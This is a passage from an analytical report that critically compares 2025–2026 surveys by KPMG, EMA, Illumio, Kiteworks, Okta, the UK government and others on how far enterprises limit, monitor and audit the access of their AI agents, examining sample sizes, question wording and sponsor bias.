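The average respondent chose 1.7 of these four answers in the second quarter and 2.4 in the third. The sensitive-data answer made up about 26% of the choices in both quarters. Companies may have added safeguards of every kind as they deployed more agents, which is how CIO Dive presents the results. But a different group of respondents, or a questionnaire that led people to tick more boxes, would produce the same pattern.

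Some other answers in the survey changed sharply between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. The share of leaders who agreed that new "AI natives" were starting to take market share in their industry rose from 14% to 76%, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026). The share whose organisations had already changed their approach to entry-level hiring because of agents rose from 18% to 64%. These jumps are far too large to be sampling error, and it is hard to believe that so many industries and hiring policies changed within three months. It seems more likely that the respondents, the questions or people's understanding of the terms had changed. Any of these could also move the sensitive-data figure, even if no company changed its agents' permissions.

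### Two oddities in the fourth quarter of 2025

The fourth-quarter press release states that KPMG surveyed 130 leaders, but the respondents in the data tables below it total 305. With 305 respondents, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 5.5 points instead of 8.

The sector results probably explain the difference. Between 7 November and 15 December 2025, KPMG also surveyed just over 100 leaders in each of three sectors, and the averages of their answers closely match the counts in the larger tables. For example, 21%, 33% and 15% of the three groups expected agents to lead to new specialised AI roles. These figures average 23%, which matches the table's count of 71 people out of 305. The tables therefore seem to combine the three sector samples. The headline figures seem to come from the smaller, cross-industry sample, since the headline figure for deployment is 26% and the three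 sectors average 33%. The better guess for the number of people behind the 60% is therefore 130, though KPMG doesn't confirm it.

The headline deployment figure is itself odd because it fell 16 points from 42% in one quarter, which is more than the margin of about 11. KPMG writes that the decline does not match what it sees among leading enterprises, which it says are preparing to scale up their agents. Steve Chase, who leads the firm's AI work, adds that leaders have adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". That could explain the fall, but so could a change in who answered, and KPMG offers only its experience with clients as support.

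If Chase is right, the sensitive-data figures of 63% and 60% also measure different things, even though they are close. A leader who counted a simple e-mail assistant as an agent in September but not in December would have been describing restrictions on different software each time.

### What KPMG reported in 2026

KPMG's decks for the first two quarters of 2026 do not report the sensitive-data answer. They feature output review most prominently, in which a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents chose this answer, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports 52%. These samples, of 237 and 204 people, were larger than earlier ones, but the five-point fall is still within the margin of error of about nine points. Neither figure can substitute for the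 missing sensitive-data figure, because output review happens only after the agent has read the data.

The first-quarter figure is also uncertain because two KPMG documents on the same survey disagree. The press release, *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), states that 63% of organisations require human validation of agents' outputs, while the deck gives 57%. The six-point gap is about as large as the sampling error for 237 respondents. Either one figure is a mistake or the two measure slightly different things, and neither document explains which.

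In KPMG's second-quarter deck, output review is the top approach to managing agent risk, at 52%. KPMG may have removed the sensitive-data answer from the questionnaire, but if it was still an option, at most 52% chose it, compared with 60% at the end of 2025. That would not show that companies had relaxed their rules, because an eight-point difference between samples of 130 and 204 is within the margin of error.

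KPMG's summary page for the third quarter of 2026 again gives no figure for sensitive data. It reports that 49% of organisations have defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit autonomous decisions by AI. This restricts what an agent may decide, but not necessarily what it can read. The page also reports that 73% of leaders are confident that they can manage AI risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier, but their confidence is weak evidence of what an agent's access token permits.

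The latest figure in the series is the 60% from late 2025. Since then, the share of companies that say they have deployed agents has risen from 26% to 62%, though KPMG defines deployment loosely. Some of the leaders who chose the sensitive-data answer in 2025 were describing rules for agents that their companies had not yet started using.

### Why the other 40% may still have controls

Even if the survey had been perfectly accurate and exactly 60% of leaders had chosen the answer, the other 40% would still come from several kinds of company, some with strong controls.

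A retailer might honestly leave the sensitive-data answer blank if its refund agent receives a token for a single order, with the customer's date of birth and card number hidden. Software enforces these limits and nobody reviews each lookup, although the agent can read much less than one with a shared key and a manager's signature. A company that bans its agents from sensitive data altogether might also skip the answer, since it has no oversight to describe. So might one that finished the work a year ago and has nothing left to put in place in the next 6 to 12 months.

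The question makes such omissions more likely because it asks which answers *best* describe the organisation's measures, so a leader could reasonably choose the two most important and stop. To count missing controls, KPMG would have to ask about each control separately and offer "no" and "don't know" as answers. Some of the 40% surely let agents read sensitive data without restriction, but the published results are not enough to estimate how many.

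The 60% figure has a similar problem. If the headline figures all come from the same 130 people, about 78 leaders chose the sensitive-data answer and about 34 worked for organisations that had deployed agents. At least 44 of the 78 must therefore have worked for organisations that had not deployed any. Some of these organisations were running pilots, which can also use real customer records, and may have restricted the pilots' access. Leaders at the others could only have been describing their plans.

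The figures are even less informative about the 34 organisations with deployed agents. All 34 could have chosen the answer, with the other 44 choices coming from the 96 organisations without deployed agents. It is also possible that none of the 34 did, because the other 96 could account for all 78 choices. Neither extreme is likely, but KPMG could narrow the range considerably by publishing the answer separately for organisations with deployed agents.

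KPMG also leaves "human oversight" undefined, so the answer could mean that a person approves the access once, approves each use, or reviews the output. Some evidence suggests that not all of the leaders surveyed meant approval of each use. In the third quarter of 2025, 63% chose the sensitive-data answer and 42% chose output review without oversight of each action. These add up to 105%, so at least about 5% chose both, and the real overlap was probably larger. Leaders who chose both may have meant that someone approves the access once or checks the result afterwards.

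Even with a clearer definition, the people KPMG surveys might not know the answer. They are senior executives and business leaders, who are well placed to know their company's policy but less likely to know whether a developer gave the refund agent a narrow token or copied the website's old key into its settings. The safest reading of the 60% is that, in late 2025, a majority of the leaders KPMG surveyed said their companies were restricting agents' access to sensitive data in some way, or planned to. To learn how many had succeeded, a survey would have to ask the people who run the agents what those agents can open today, and preferably check the answers against the systems' records.

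## Surveys of the controls in force

Several surveys in 2026 asked about companies' current arrangements, whereas KPMG's asked about the next 6 to 12 months. The IT research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) produced one of the most detailed, *Agents Without Guardrails*, in August 2026 for Cequence, which sells security software for AI agents. It is separate from Cequence's report with KPMG. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were "deploying or evaluating" agents.

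TechInformed adds that 91% of the respondents worked in technology functions, so they were probably better placed than KPMG's business leaders to know how an agent gets its credentials. Companies that were only evaluating agents could take part, but about 83% of respondents said they ran six or more, so most were describing agents that already existed.

### Confidence and practice

EMA asked how confident the leaders were that their agents had no more access than they needed. In all, 94% were confident: 48.5% very and 45.5% somewhat. EMA also asked how agents receive their access, and SecureWorld reports these answers:

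- 32.7% give agents least-privilege access, scoped to the task.
- 38.1% give broad standing access and review it periodically.
- 7.9% give broad access and rarely or never review it.
- Nearly 11% give an agent the full permissions of whoever deployed it.
- Almost 9% have no consistent process.

If 94% of respondents were confident and only 32.7% used least privilege, at least 61% were confident without using it. By the same subtraction, at least 16% of all respondents were "very confident" without using it.

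Some of these people may have had reasons for their confidence. An agent that inherits a junior clerk's permissions may not be able to open much, and a company that reviews broad access every month may believe its last review removed the excess. According to TechInformed, the access question was about new agents, so a company could also have narrowed an agent's permissions later. Still, 46% of respondents said they gave agents broad standing access, which is almost by definition more than a single task needs.

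Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks such confidence usually reflects compliance. When a company has a policy and staff follow the workflow, everyone assumes the result is secure. His explanation is plausible, but EMA's figures don't test it.

Illumio, another security firm, found a similar gap when it surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of them said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, while 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

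Syskit, which sells tools for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with 500 or more employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 91% were confident they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any given moment, 55% would need a day or longer to produce a complete access report for an outside auditor.

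These gaps partly reflect differences between the questions. A company can easily say yes when asked whether it has visibility, but a single unlogged tool means it must say no when asked whether it can audit every action. A company may also know what its agents can reach without having written a policy about it. General statements of confidence are therefore a poor substitute for answers about specific controls, but the 35-point difference in Illumio's results doesn't mean that 35% of respondents were wrong about their own systems.

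### Limits on tasks and data

Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how companies share sensitive data, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals at organisations with 1,000 or more employees in the second quarter of 2026. Its *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* reports that 26% had "purpose binding", a technical control that restricts an agent to its authorised task and data.

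This is close to least privilege, and the figure differs from EMA's 32.7% by 6.7 percentage points. Even if both firms had sampled at random, samples of these sizes could differ by up to about 7.6 points by chance alone.

Kiteworks concludes that the other 74% do not technically restrict their agents. But some of those organisations may have had no agents to restrict, because only 64% had AI in production and both percentages appear to be shares of the same sample. If all of the 26% with purpose binding had AI in production, the control covered about 41% of the organisations that did (26 ÷ 64).

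A similar-looking figure in Illumio's survey measures something else, the share of respondents (25%) who named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls for AI. According to Zorz, this answer came last, while built-in guardrails, outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top.

The 25% counts only organisations that named defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls, so the share that define them at all could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent single-order tokens, runs it in a sandbox and has a clerk approve refunds above €50. If its security manager names the sandbox and the clerk as the two main controls, the 25% leaves out the retailer, even though its agent has a strict list of permissions.

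Ranking last also means less than it seems to, because the lowest share may not be far below the average. If every respondent named exactly two controls, the shares add up to 200%. With the lowest at 25%, there can have been at most eight options, and with eight, each would have scored 25%. With six, the average would be 33%. The ranking does show that respondents thought of other controls first, which is of some interest because 69% of them said that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat.

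A company can also check for excess access before it turns on an AI tool. In Syskit's survey, 43% of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and over-sharing before deployment. The other 57% includes those that did a partial review, though Poireault's headline says that most organisations "skip" such reviews.

It is also unclear which organisations the 43% is a share of. Poireault's article gives it as a share of all respondents, but its summary line gives it as a share of organisations with AI agents deployed in Microsoft 365. Since 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool, 43% of all respondents could be 57% of those with a tool, which is a majority. In either case, a review only finds the files that are open to too many people, and someone still has to restrict access to them.

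### Runtime checks and identities

EMA found that 34.2% of respondents check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. According to TechInformed, another 38% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions.

Some companies may have runtime checks that their managers don't think of as such, since an MCP server with authorisation switched on is supposed to check the token at every request. Respondents may have taken the question to mean a stricter check of whether an action suits the current task. If they meant only the token check, the 34.2% overstates the protection, because a token with broad permissions passes every time. The published results give only separate totals, so they don't show how many of the 34.2% also used least privilege.

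The question on identities is better designed because its answers distinguish having a rule from enforcing it. Of the respondents, 54.5% required unique identities for all agents and enforced the rule, while 32.2% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. If the question had covered only whether the rule existed, about 87% would have answered yes.

Another 3% said their agents share or inherit credentials from people or service accounts. The figure was much higher in a survey by Okta, which sells identity-management software. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 chief information security officers and other security executives, and found that 21% of organisations used "shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions" for agents.

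The two results are compatible. An agent with its own service account and access to everything would count towards Okta's 21%, and it could also count as having a unique identity in EMA's survey. Similarly, a company can copy an employee's permissions to an agent without sharing her password, which may explain why nearly 11% of EMA's respondents gave agents all of their deployer's permissions but only 3% reported shared or inherited credentials.

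### Inventories and audit trails

Cequence and several news reports state that 47% of organisations cannot reliably list all their agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports the underlying responses. It found that 53% had an automated, centralised inventory, 18% kept one by hand, and 28.2% had only partial visibility. The 47% therefore counts every manual inventory as unreliable. That may be fair for a company with hundreds of agents, but a company with six could keep an accurate list in a spreadsheet. The 28.2% is a safer estimate of the share of organisations that know their list is incomplete.

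*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a post on Cequence's blog, reports that 56.4% of organisations allow only approved MCP connections between agents and outside tools. Only 49% of those have a dedicated team that regularly maintains the approved list, or about 28% of all respondents. Another 14% let agents connect through MCP without restriction.

The surveys' findings are closest on audit trails. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a specific agent had done in the past 30 days. In Illumio's, 49% could audit every action, and the other 51% could not or didn't know. In Kiteworks's, half of organisations could not produce a complete AI audit trail within one business day, while 17% could do so within an hour and, apparently, a further 27% within the day. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports a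 similar share from research by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These four figures lie between 40% and 51%, although the questions set different standards. A large minority of big organisations, perhaps half, would probably struggle to reconstruct what an agent had read. The Syskit survey used a stricter test, and only 4% of respondents could produce an access report within an hour. However, that report covers who can open sensitive data, including people, not what an agent has opened.

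### Who approves, and what still needs approval

In EMA's survey, technology chiefs approve agent deployments far more often than security chiefs do. Security staff still appear to have influence, since 67.8% of respondents said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. The approval question was also about launching an agent, and a technology chief who approves a launch may never see which records the agent can open. The data's owner may have approved that access separately.

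Cequence's figure of 31% for abandoned pilots, from the same survey, is a share of respondents, although its press release presents it as a share of agent pilots and SecureWorld and others repeat this with 30%. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production; 19% said they had paused them indefinitely and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. The share of all pilots that were paused or abandoned could be much smaller or larger than 31%. Cequence does not say how many of these pilots left working credentials behind.

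The Kiteworks finding on approval of data access is the closest match to KPMG's question. Kiteworks found that 30% of organisations had human review before an AI system accesses high-risk data, compared with 60% in KPMG's last published result. A large difference is to be expected, because KPMG's answer also covered plans and any form of oversight.

Illumio's most widely reported figure is that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company counts towards the 70% if it allows just one such decision, even one that doesn't involve sensitive data. The retailer would count if it had stopped asking a clerk to approve refunds under €50. Dropping that approval could be an improvement if the clerk had been approving refunds without checking them and the retailer had since introduced single-order tokens. The survey doesn't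 show how many companies replaced the approval with a narrower permission and how many simply removed it.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. This is worrying because it would let software make decisions that a sign-off requirement reserves for the data's owner. The figure measures attitudes, though, and some of these respondents may not have allowed it in practice.

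Security teams seem more cautious in their own work. Darktrace, a security company, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some corrective actions on its own in their security operations centre, while 70% let it act only with human approval. Illumio's 70% and Darktrace's 70% can both be true, since a company can let its refund agent act without approval while requiring a person to approve server shutdowns.

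### General verdicts

Some surveys ask for an overall judgement. Okta asked security executives how far they agreed with statements such as "I know where my agents are". Fewer than half were confident that they could identify all their agents (47%), control what those agents access (46%) or authorise what individual agents can do (45%). Fewer than 30% strongly agreed.

The last of these results depends on a strictly worded statement. Okta's summary describes the control as authorising what individual agents can do, but the body of the report describes it as authorising "individual tool calls using context and intent clues". A company that limits each agent with narrow, fixed permissions could honestly disagree with that statement.

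In Deloitte's survey, 21% said their organisations had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of what such a model includes are clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone and those that need human approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of the full chain of actions. Organisations with two of these might not call their model mature, while some with none might. The 21% therefore doesn't show how many use any single control, and the other 79% are not all without safeguards.

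Pogorelec reports that 87% of respondents to Vanson Bourne's November 2026 survey said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI. The same percentage wanted AI projects authorised faster to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also thought approval and control should be more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both.

A company can both speed up approvals and reduce what its agents can reach by replacing a long form with a standard, narrow token. But the 87% doesn't measure how many companies lack controls, because a careful security manager may want improvements to a system that already works. In the same survey, 94% said that governance and risk management needed further development. Because nearly everyone gave that answer, it is of little use for distinguishing protected companies from unprotected ones.

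### The figures by safeguard

The table gives publication dates, except for Kiteworks and Okta, where it gives survey dates. Pogorelec's article names no sponsor for the Vanson Bourne survey, though it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT services company.

| Safeguard | What the figure counts | % | Base | Sponsor | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | New agents get only the access their task needs | 32.7 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence | August 2026 |
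| Task and data limits | A technical control restricts agents to authorised tasks and data | 26 | 459 security and compliance professionals | Kiteworks | April–June 2026 |
| Defined permissions | Respondent names them among two main controls | 25 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Illumio | October 2026 |
| Access policy | A formal policy defines what agents may access | 22 | 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 | Syskit | September 2026 |
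| Permission review | Organisation completed a thorough review before deployment | 43 | 327, or only those with AI tools | Syskit | September 2026 |
| Runtime check | Organisation evaluates authorisation when an agent attempts an action | 34.2 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence | August 2026 |
| Human review | A person reviews before AI accesses high-risk data | 30 | 459 security and compliance professionals | Kiteworks | April–June 2026 |
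| Unique identities | Organisation requires them for all agents and enforces the rule | 54.5 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence | August 2026 |
| 30-day audit trail | Organisation *cannot* easily produce a complete one | 46 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence | August 2026 |
| Full audit | Organisation can see and audit every agent action | 49 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Illumio | October 2026 |
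| Central control | Respondent is confident of controlling what agents access | 46 | 306 security executives | Okta | June 2026 |
| Governance model | Respondent calls the organisation's model mature | 21 | 3,235 business and technology leaders | Deloitte | January 2026 |
| Approval and control | Respondent says a better approach is needed | 87 | 3,600 business decision-makers | Not named | November 2026 |

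### Why the figures differ

Question wording probably explains the largest differences between the surveys. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, while in Okta's only 46% were confident of controlling what agents access. A manager can believe that the company's agents have roughly the right permissions and still doubt that anyone could change all those permissions from one place.

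A third survey seems to contradict EMA's. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* reports that 74% of respondents said AI agents often end up with more access than they need. The alliance conducted the survey for Aembit, which sells identity software. It questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). The alliance's statement concerns AI agents in general, while EMA asked leaders about their own. People may well think that over-permissioned agents are common and that theirs are an exception, but if the first belief is true, most of them cannot be right about the second.

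The respondent's job also affects the answer. Darktrace found that 18% of executives believed AI had high autonomy in their security operations, compared with 14% of all respondents. The difference is small and could be reversed on other subjects, but it shows that people at similar companies can describe the same systems differently. The managers in Vanson Bourne's survey reported on their own teams, while the security chiefs in Okta's answered for whole organisations, including agents that other departments may have set up without telling them.

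The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Kiteworks reports that 40% of the developers in the survey said they gave agents access that stays live after the task has finished. Developers can report what they do, while a security chief at the same firm might know only the rule that such access should expire.

The surveys also differ in how many respondents had agents. EMA included organisations that were evaluating agents, Syskit counted pilots of tools such as Copilot, and Kiteworks included organisations with no AI in production. A company without agents may answer "no" to every control, which makes protection look rarer than it is among companies with agents. It may also describe its plans, as in KPMG's survey, which makes protection look more common than it is.

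### What the sponsors sell

A vendor can influence a survey without falsifying any answers, for example by choosing what to ask. Cequence's survey asked whether companies check authorisation at the moment of action. Dasher, its marketing vice-president, uses the low result to argue that authorisation must become a "runtime discipline", and then recommends Cequence's AI Gateway, which checks agents' actions at runtime. Illumio, which sells what Security MEA's *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era* calls breach containment, concludes from its survey that businesses should restrict what AI systems can reach. Both recommendations are sound, and the six national cyber agencies recommend much the same, but a company selling training or encryption would probably have found a different gap.

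Sellers also interpret the survey results, sometimes in opposite ways. Okta found that one in four security chiefs treat agents exactly as they treat human identities. Okta, which sells a product designed for agents, says this is a weakness because tools built for people don't suit agents. Kiteworks, which sells a system that applies one policy to people and agents alike, calls it good practice that three in four organisations fail to follow. A company that treats agents like staff might give them narrow permissions or far too many, so the figure supports neither reading.

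Confidence figures are just as open to interpretation. Cequence treats 94% confidence as a sign of complacency, while Okta treats 46% as a sign that companies lack control. A security firm could probably have used any result on this question to sell its products.

Composite scores can make the situation look worse than the survey answers do. Kiteworks' *AI Readiness Score of 16 Out of 100 Exposes a Critical Controls Gap* (2026) takes its headline figure from an index that multiplies a score for general data security, which averaged 39, by one for AI governance, which averaged 35. Multiplying makes the result lower than either score, so an organisation with half the controls on each list would score only 25. On average, companies had more than a third of the recommended controls, but a reader who sees "16 out of 100" would probably guess about a sixth.

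Kiteworks also describes its data as "measured" and "verifiable", in contrast with other firms' self-reported confidence. Asking whether a control is in place is better than asking how confident someone feels, but the answers are still self-reported. The company's documents also don't always match. Its blog post says 21% of organisations can cut off a misbehaving agent with a kill switch, while its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) says 30% have formally deployed one.

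Others have introduced more errors when repeating the results. Cequence says in its press release that the two-thirds of enterprises without least privilege all use broad standing permissions, although only 46% of respondents reported such permissions. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) presents a share of organisations as a share of agents. Nearly 40% of EMA's respondents ran more than 20 agents each, so the share of agents could be quite different.

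Ory, an identity-software company, misreports an earlier EMA survey more seriously. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* says that, among organisations without written policies on agents, 79% had deployed them anyway. Ory reports that 79% of organisations lack written policies and have already deployed agents. If, say, 20 in every 100 organisations had no policy, the original finding would describe about 16 of those 20, whereas Ory's version would describe 79 of the 100.

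### Surveys that point the same way

Kiteworks answers doubts about any one sponsor by comparing its own survey with Okta's and 1Password's. It argues that the three separate surveys, with different respondents, confirm the same gap between agents' access and companies' control over it. The results from EMA, Illumio and Syskit could be added to these three.

The six samples agree, so one unrepresentative sample or badly worded question can't explain the pattern. On least privilege, EMA and Kiteworks asked different people in different words and got 33% and 26%. Even the most favourable reading of Kiteworks' figure, 41% of organisations with AI in production, is less than half.

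But the sponsors are only partly independent of one another, because they all sell something that a worried company might buy. If that shared interest pushes every survey towards bad news, adding more surveys won't reduce the bias. A sponsor that found most companies well protected might also decide not to publish, and nobody outside it would know.

Some of the claimed agreement between surveys is weak too. Kiteworks calls Okta's figure for security chiefs who feel in control (46%) a "mirror" of its own figure for purpose binding (26%). It also links 1Password's figure for developers who leave access running (40%) to the share of organisations that lack a kill switch (79%). These four figures measure different things, and almost any set of discouraging percentages could be matched this way.

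A better reason to take the low figures seriously is that the respondents, unlike the sponsors, have an interest in making their companies' controls look good. IT leaders who report that their agents have broad, rarely reviewed access may be admitting a fault in their own work, so they are more likely to overstate their safeguards than to understate them. EMA's respondents, 94% of whom were confident, do not seem to have been looking for reasons to criticise themselves. It is therefore more likely than not that most large organisations using agents in mid-2026 did not limit the agents' access to what each task needed.

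The exact share is much less certain. The sponsors may have lowered it through their choice of questions, and respondents may have raised it out of pride. No sponsor describes checking the answers against the permissions in respondents' systems. Arrakis used system records to study dormant agents. A similar study of live permissions, at companies that aren't all customers of the same seller, would show how far the survey answers can be trusted.

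## Which enterprises lack the safeguards: size, sector, region and experience

The UK government's annual cyber security survey is a useful check on the vendors' figures because the government doesn't sell security software and samples businesses at random. However, the survey asks about AI only in general terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the research firm Ipsos, which questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos weighted the answers by size, sector and region to represent UK businesses as a whole. The survey excludes sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

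Of these businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. DSIT reports that 24% of this combined group had "security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of using AI. Another 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans.

The question covers all AI and doesn't mention agents or the data they can read. A business could answer yes because it bans staff from pasting customer records into a chatbot. One small firm told interviewers that the only AI it ran was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website, which probably needs few safeguards.

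About a third of the group had not yet adopted any AI, so some of those without safeguards had no AI to apply them to. But even if all the businesses with safeguards were using AI, they would make up only about 35% of users (24% of 31, divided by 21).

In total, 62% of the businesses had safeguards or planned them, close to KPMG's 60%, which also includes plans. The match is partly a coincidence because the questions and the companies differ.

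The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the statistics clear and insightful, but finds that DSIT presents their uncertainty in an overly complex way. It recommends stating margins of error plainly and showing the total population behind each sample. DSIT published these results a month later and left most of the recommendations for next year.

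Readers therefore have to estimate the margin of error for the 24% themselves. According to DSIT's technical report, weighting makes the sample of 2,112 businesses about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,376. If the same ratio holds for the 31% who answered the AI question, the margin is about four percentage points either way.

### Size

DSIT's main report doesn't break down the 24% by company size, but it does give figures by size for several general safeguards. The table shows the percentage of businesses with each safeguard.

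| Employees | Businesses surveyed | Formal cyber security policy | Staff training in the past year | Review of suppliers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 1,154 | 31 | 14 | 12 |
| 10–49 | 507 | 52 | 33 | 22 |
| 50–249 | 296 | 75 | 54 | 30 |
| 250 or more | 155 | 89 | 84 | 48 |

Larger businesses do better on all three, by margins too wide to be chance. They are probably also more likely to have AI safeguards, especially as 45% of large businesses had adopted AI tools, compared with 21% of all businesses.

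The 24% figure is almost no guide to large companies, because businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 97% of the UK total. Whether the rate among the rest was 10% or 90%, the overall figure would change by only a few points. DSIT acknowledges that its survey offers limited insight into large businesses, and it ran a separate survey of larger organisations until 2025.

Companies with good general security don't necessarily extend it to agents. In the UK survey, 96% of large businesses restricted administrator rights to specific users, whereas only about a third of the large organisations in EMA's survey gave new agents least-privilege access. The samples differ, but one company could have the first safeguard and lack the second. For example, a retailer may guard its administrator accounts closely and still give its refund agent the website's old key.

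Among companies that are already large, further size seems to make little difference. Kiteworks scores organisations from 0 to 100 according to how many of 19 AI governance measures they have, including limits on agents' tasks and data, human review and audit logs. The averages by number of employees are:

- **1,000–4,999:** 34.9, from 211 respondents.
- **5,000–9,999:** 35.2, from 111.
- **10,000–25,000:** 34.6, from 63.
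- **More than 25,000:** 33.4, from 65.

Each measure is worth 5.3 points, so the whole range is about a third of one measure. Kiteworks nevertheless concludes that the very largest companies are failing to turn their security spending into governance, because they reached its top group at only 0.55 times the average rate. In another table in the same report, which uses a slightly different cut-off, their rate is 1.02 times the average. With 65 companies, these rates correspond to seven or eight companies in the top group and about twelve, respectively.

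Enterprises that spend a larger share of their IT budget on security don't score much higher either. Respondents who spent at least a quarter averaged 39.7 on Kiteworks' score for general data security, against 39.2 for all respondents.

### Sector

Banks, hospitals and insurers may control their agents better than most companies do, because they have more rules to follow and regulators who can punish them. KPMG's industry edition could have tested this, since it surveyed just over 100 leaders in each of three sectors in late 2025. It reports that 40% of banks had deployed agents, as had 36% of technology, media and telecoms companies and 24% of asset managers and private equity firms, but deployment rates don't show how well companies control their agents. With samples of this size, the four-point gap between banks and technology companies could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap between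 banks and asset managers probably isn't.

The release doesn't give any sector's answers on sensitive data, human oversight or prohibited autonomous decisions. It reports only one answer to the question about agent risks, which is that 76% of asset managers and private equity firms planned to use agents from trusted technology providers. A trusted provider may build a safer agent, but the customer still decides which records the agent can open.

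KPMG also writes that banks put 69% of their AI budgets into risk and compliance, 11 points more than companies in general. This more likely means that 69% of the bankers surveyed chose risk and compliance as one of the areas they fund, since the literal reading would leave less than a third of banks' AI budgets for everything else. The figure shows attention to risk, but not what data the banks' agents can access.

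Kiteworks publishes the most detailed sector results. The table gives average scores out of 100. The numbers of respondents are estimated from Kiteworks' percentages, except for defence contractors, where Kiteworks gives the number.

| Sector | Respondents | General data security | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and utilities | 18 | 43 | 39 |
| Manufacturing | 73 | 43 | 37 |
| Financial services | 73 | 43 | 36 |
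| Healthcare | 37 | 42 | 36 |
| Professional services | 28 | 33 | 36 |
| Technology | 165 | 41 | 35 |
| Legal | 23 | 27 | 28 |
| Education | 18 | 25 | 27 |
| Federal government | 18 | 23 | 25 |
| Defence contractors | 3 | 15 | 23 |

The first six sectors are too close to rank reliably on AI governance, since their scores are within four points of one another, which is less than one measure out of 19. Rankings at the bottom of the table are little more reliable, because a single respondent moving from 0 to 100 would change the average for energy, education or federal government by more than five points.

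The three defence contractors are too few to rank. Kiteworks still discusses in a box why companies under a mandatory US defence security standard do so badly, and it gives their AI governance score as 23 in one place and 25 in another.

Financial services offers some evidence that regulation helps. The sector scores well above legal and education on general security, which Kiteworks credits to rules such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. In the UK survey, 54% of finance and insurance businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of all businesses and 20% in retail and wholesale. DSIT's interviews also suggested that organisations in highly regulated fields such as healthcare check their suppliers more formally.

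On AI governance, however, financial services scores about the same as manufacturing and only a point or so above the survey average. Manufacturing also matches financial services on general security, though it isn't subject to the same financial rules. Law firms, which have strict duties of confidentiality, score much lower on both. Regulation may have pushed companies to build older safeguards, such as encryption and data classification, but not yet to extend them to AI.

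Healthcare's ranking depends heavily on the cut-off for the leading group. Kiteworks reports that with a threshold of 45 on both scores, healthcare organisations reached this group at 1.57 times the average rate, the highest of any sector. With a threshold of 50, the rate was 0.88 times the average, and the number of healthcare leaders fell from about 13 to about 6. Because the scores rise in steps, the five-point increase requires one more security control and one more AI measure.

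The UK survey covers one part of the public sector, state education. DSIT asked schools, colleges and universities that were using or considering AI the same question it asked businesses, and far more of them had safeguards.

| Institution | Surveyed | Had adopted AI (%) | Had AI safeguards, among those using or considering it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 273 | 53 | 56 |
| Secondary schools | 222 | 53 | 59 |
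| Further education colleges | 33 | 82 | 66 |
| Universities | 49 | 63 | 49 |

The gap between schools and businesses is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that a school protects data better than a company of the same size, because most of the businesses have fewer than ten employees. The colleges' lead over the universities is within the margin of error, which DSIT puts at up to 16 points for colleges and 12 for universities. The margin is wider for a question that only some institutions answered.

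Organisations that have safeguards for AI don't always protect the data itself. Almost half of universities (49%) said they held personal data on staff or students without protecting it through techniques such as anonymisation or encryption, compared with 14% of businesses. An agent with broad access to a university's records might therefore expose more data than one at a business with no AI policy.

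Education does badly in Kiteworks' survey and well in DSIT's. The results don't conflict, because Kiteworks compares large organisations with each other. Its sample includes about 18 educational organisations, nearly all of which presumably have at least 1,000 employees.

### Region

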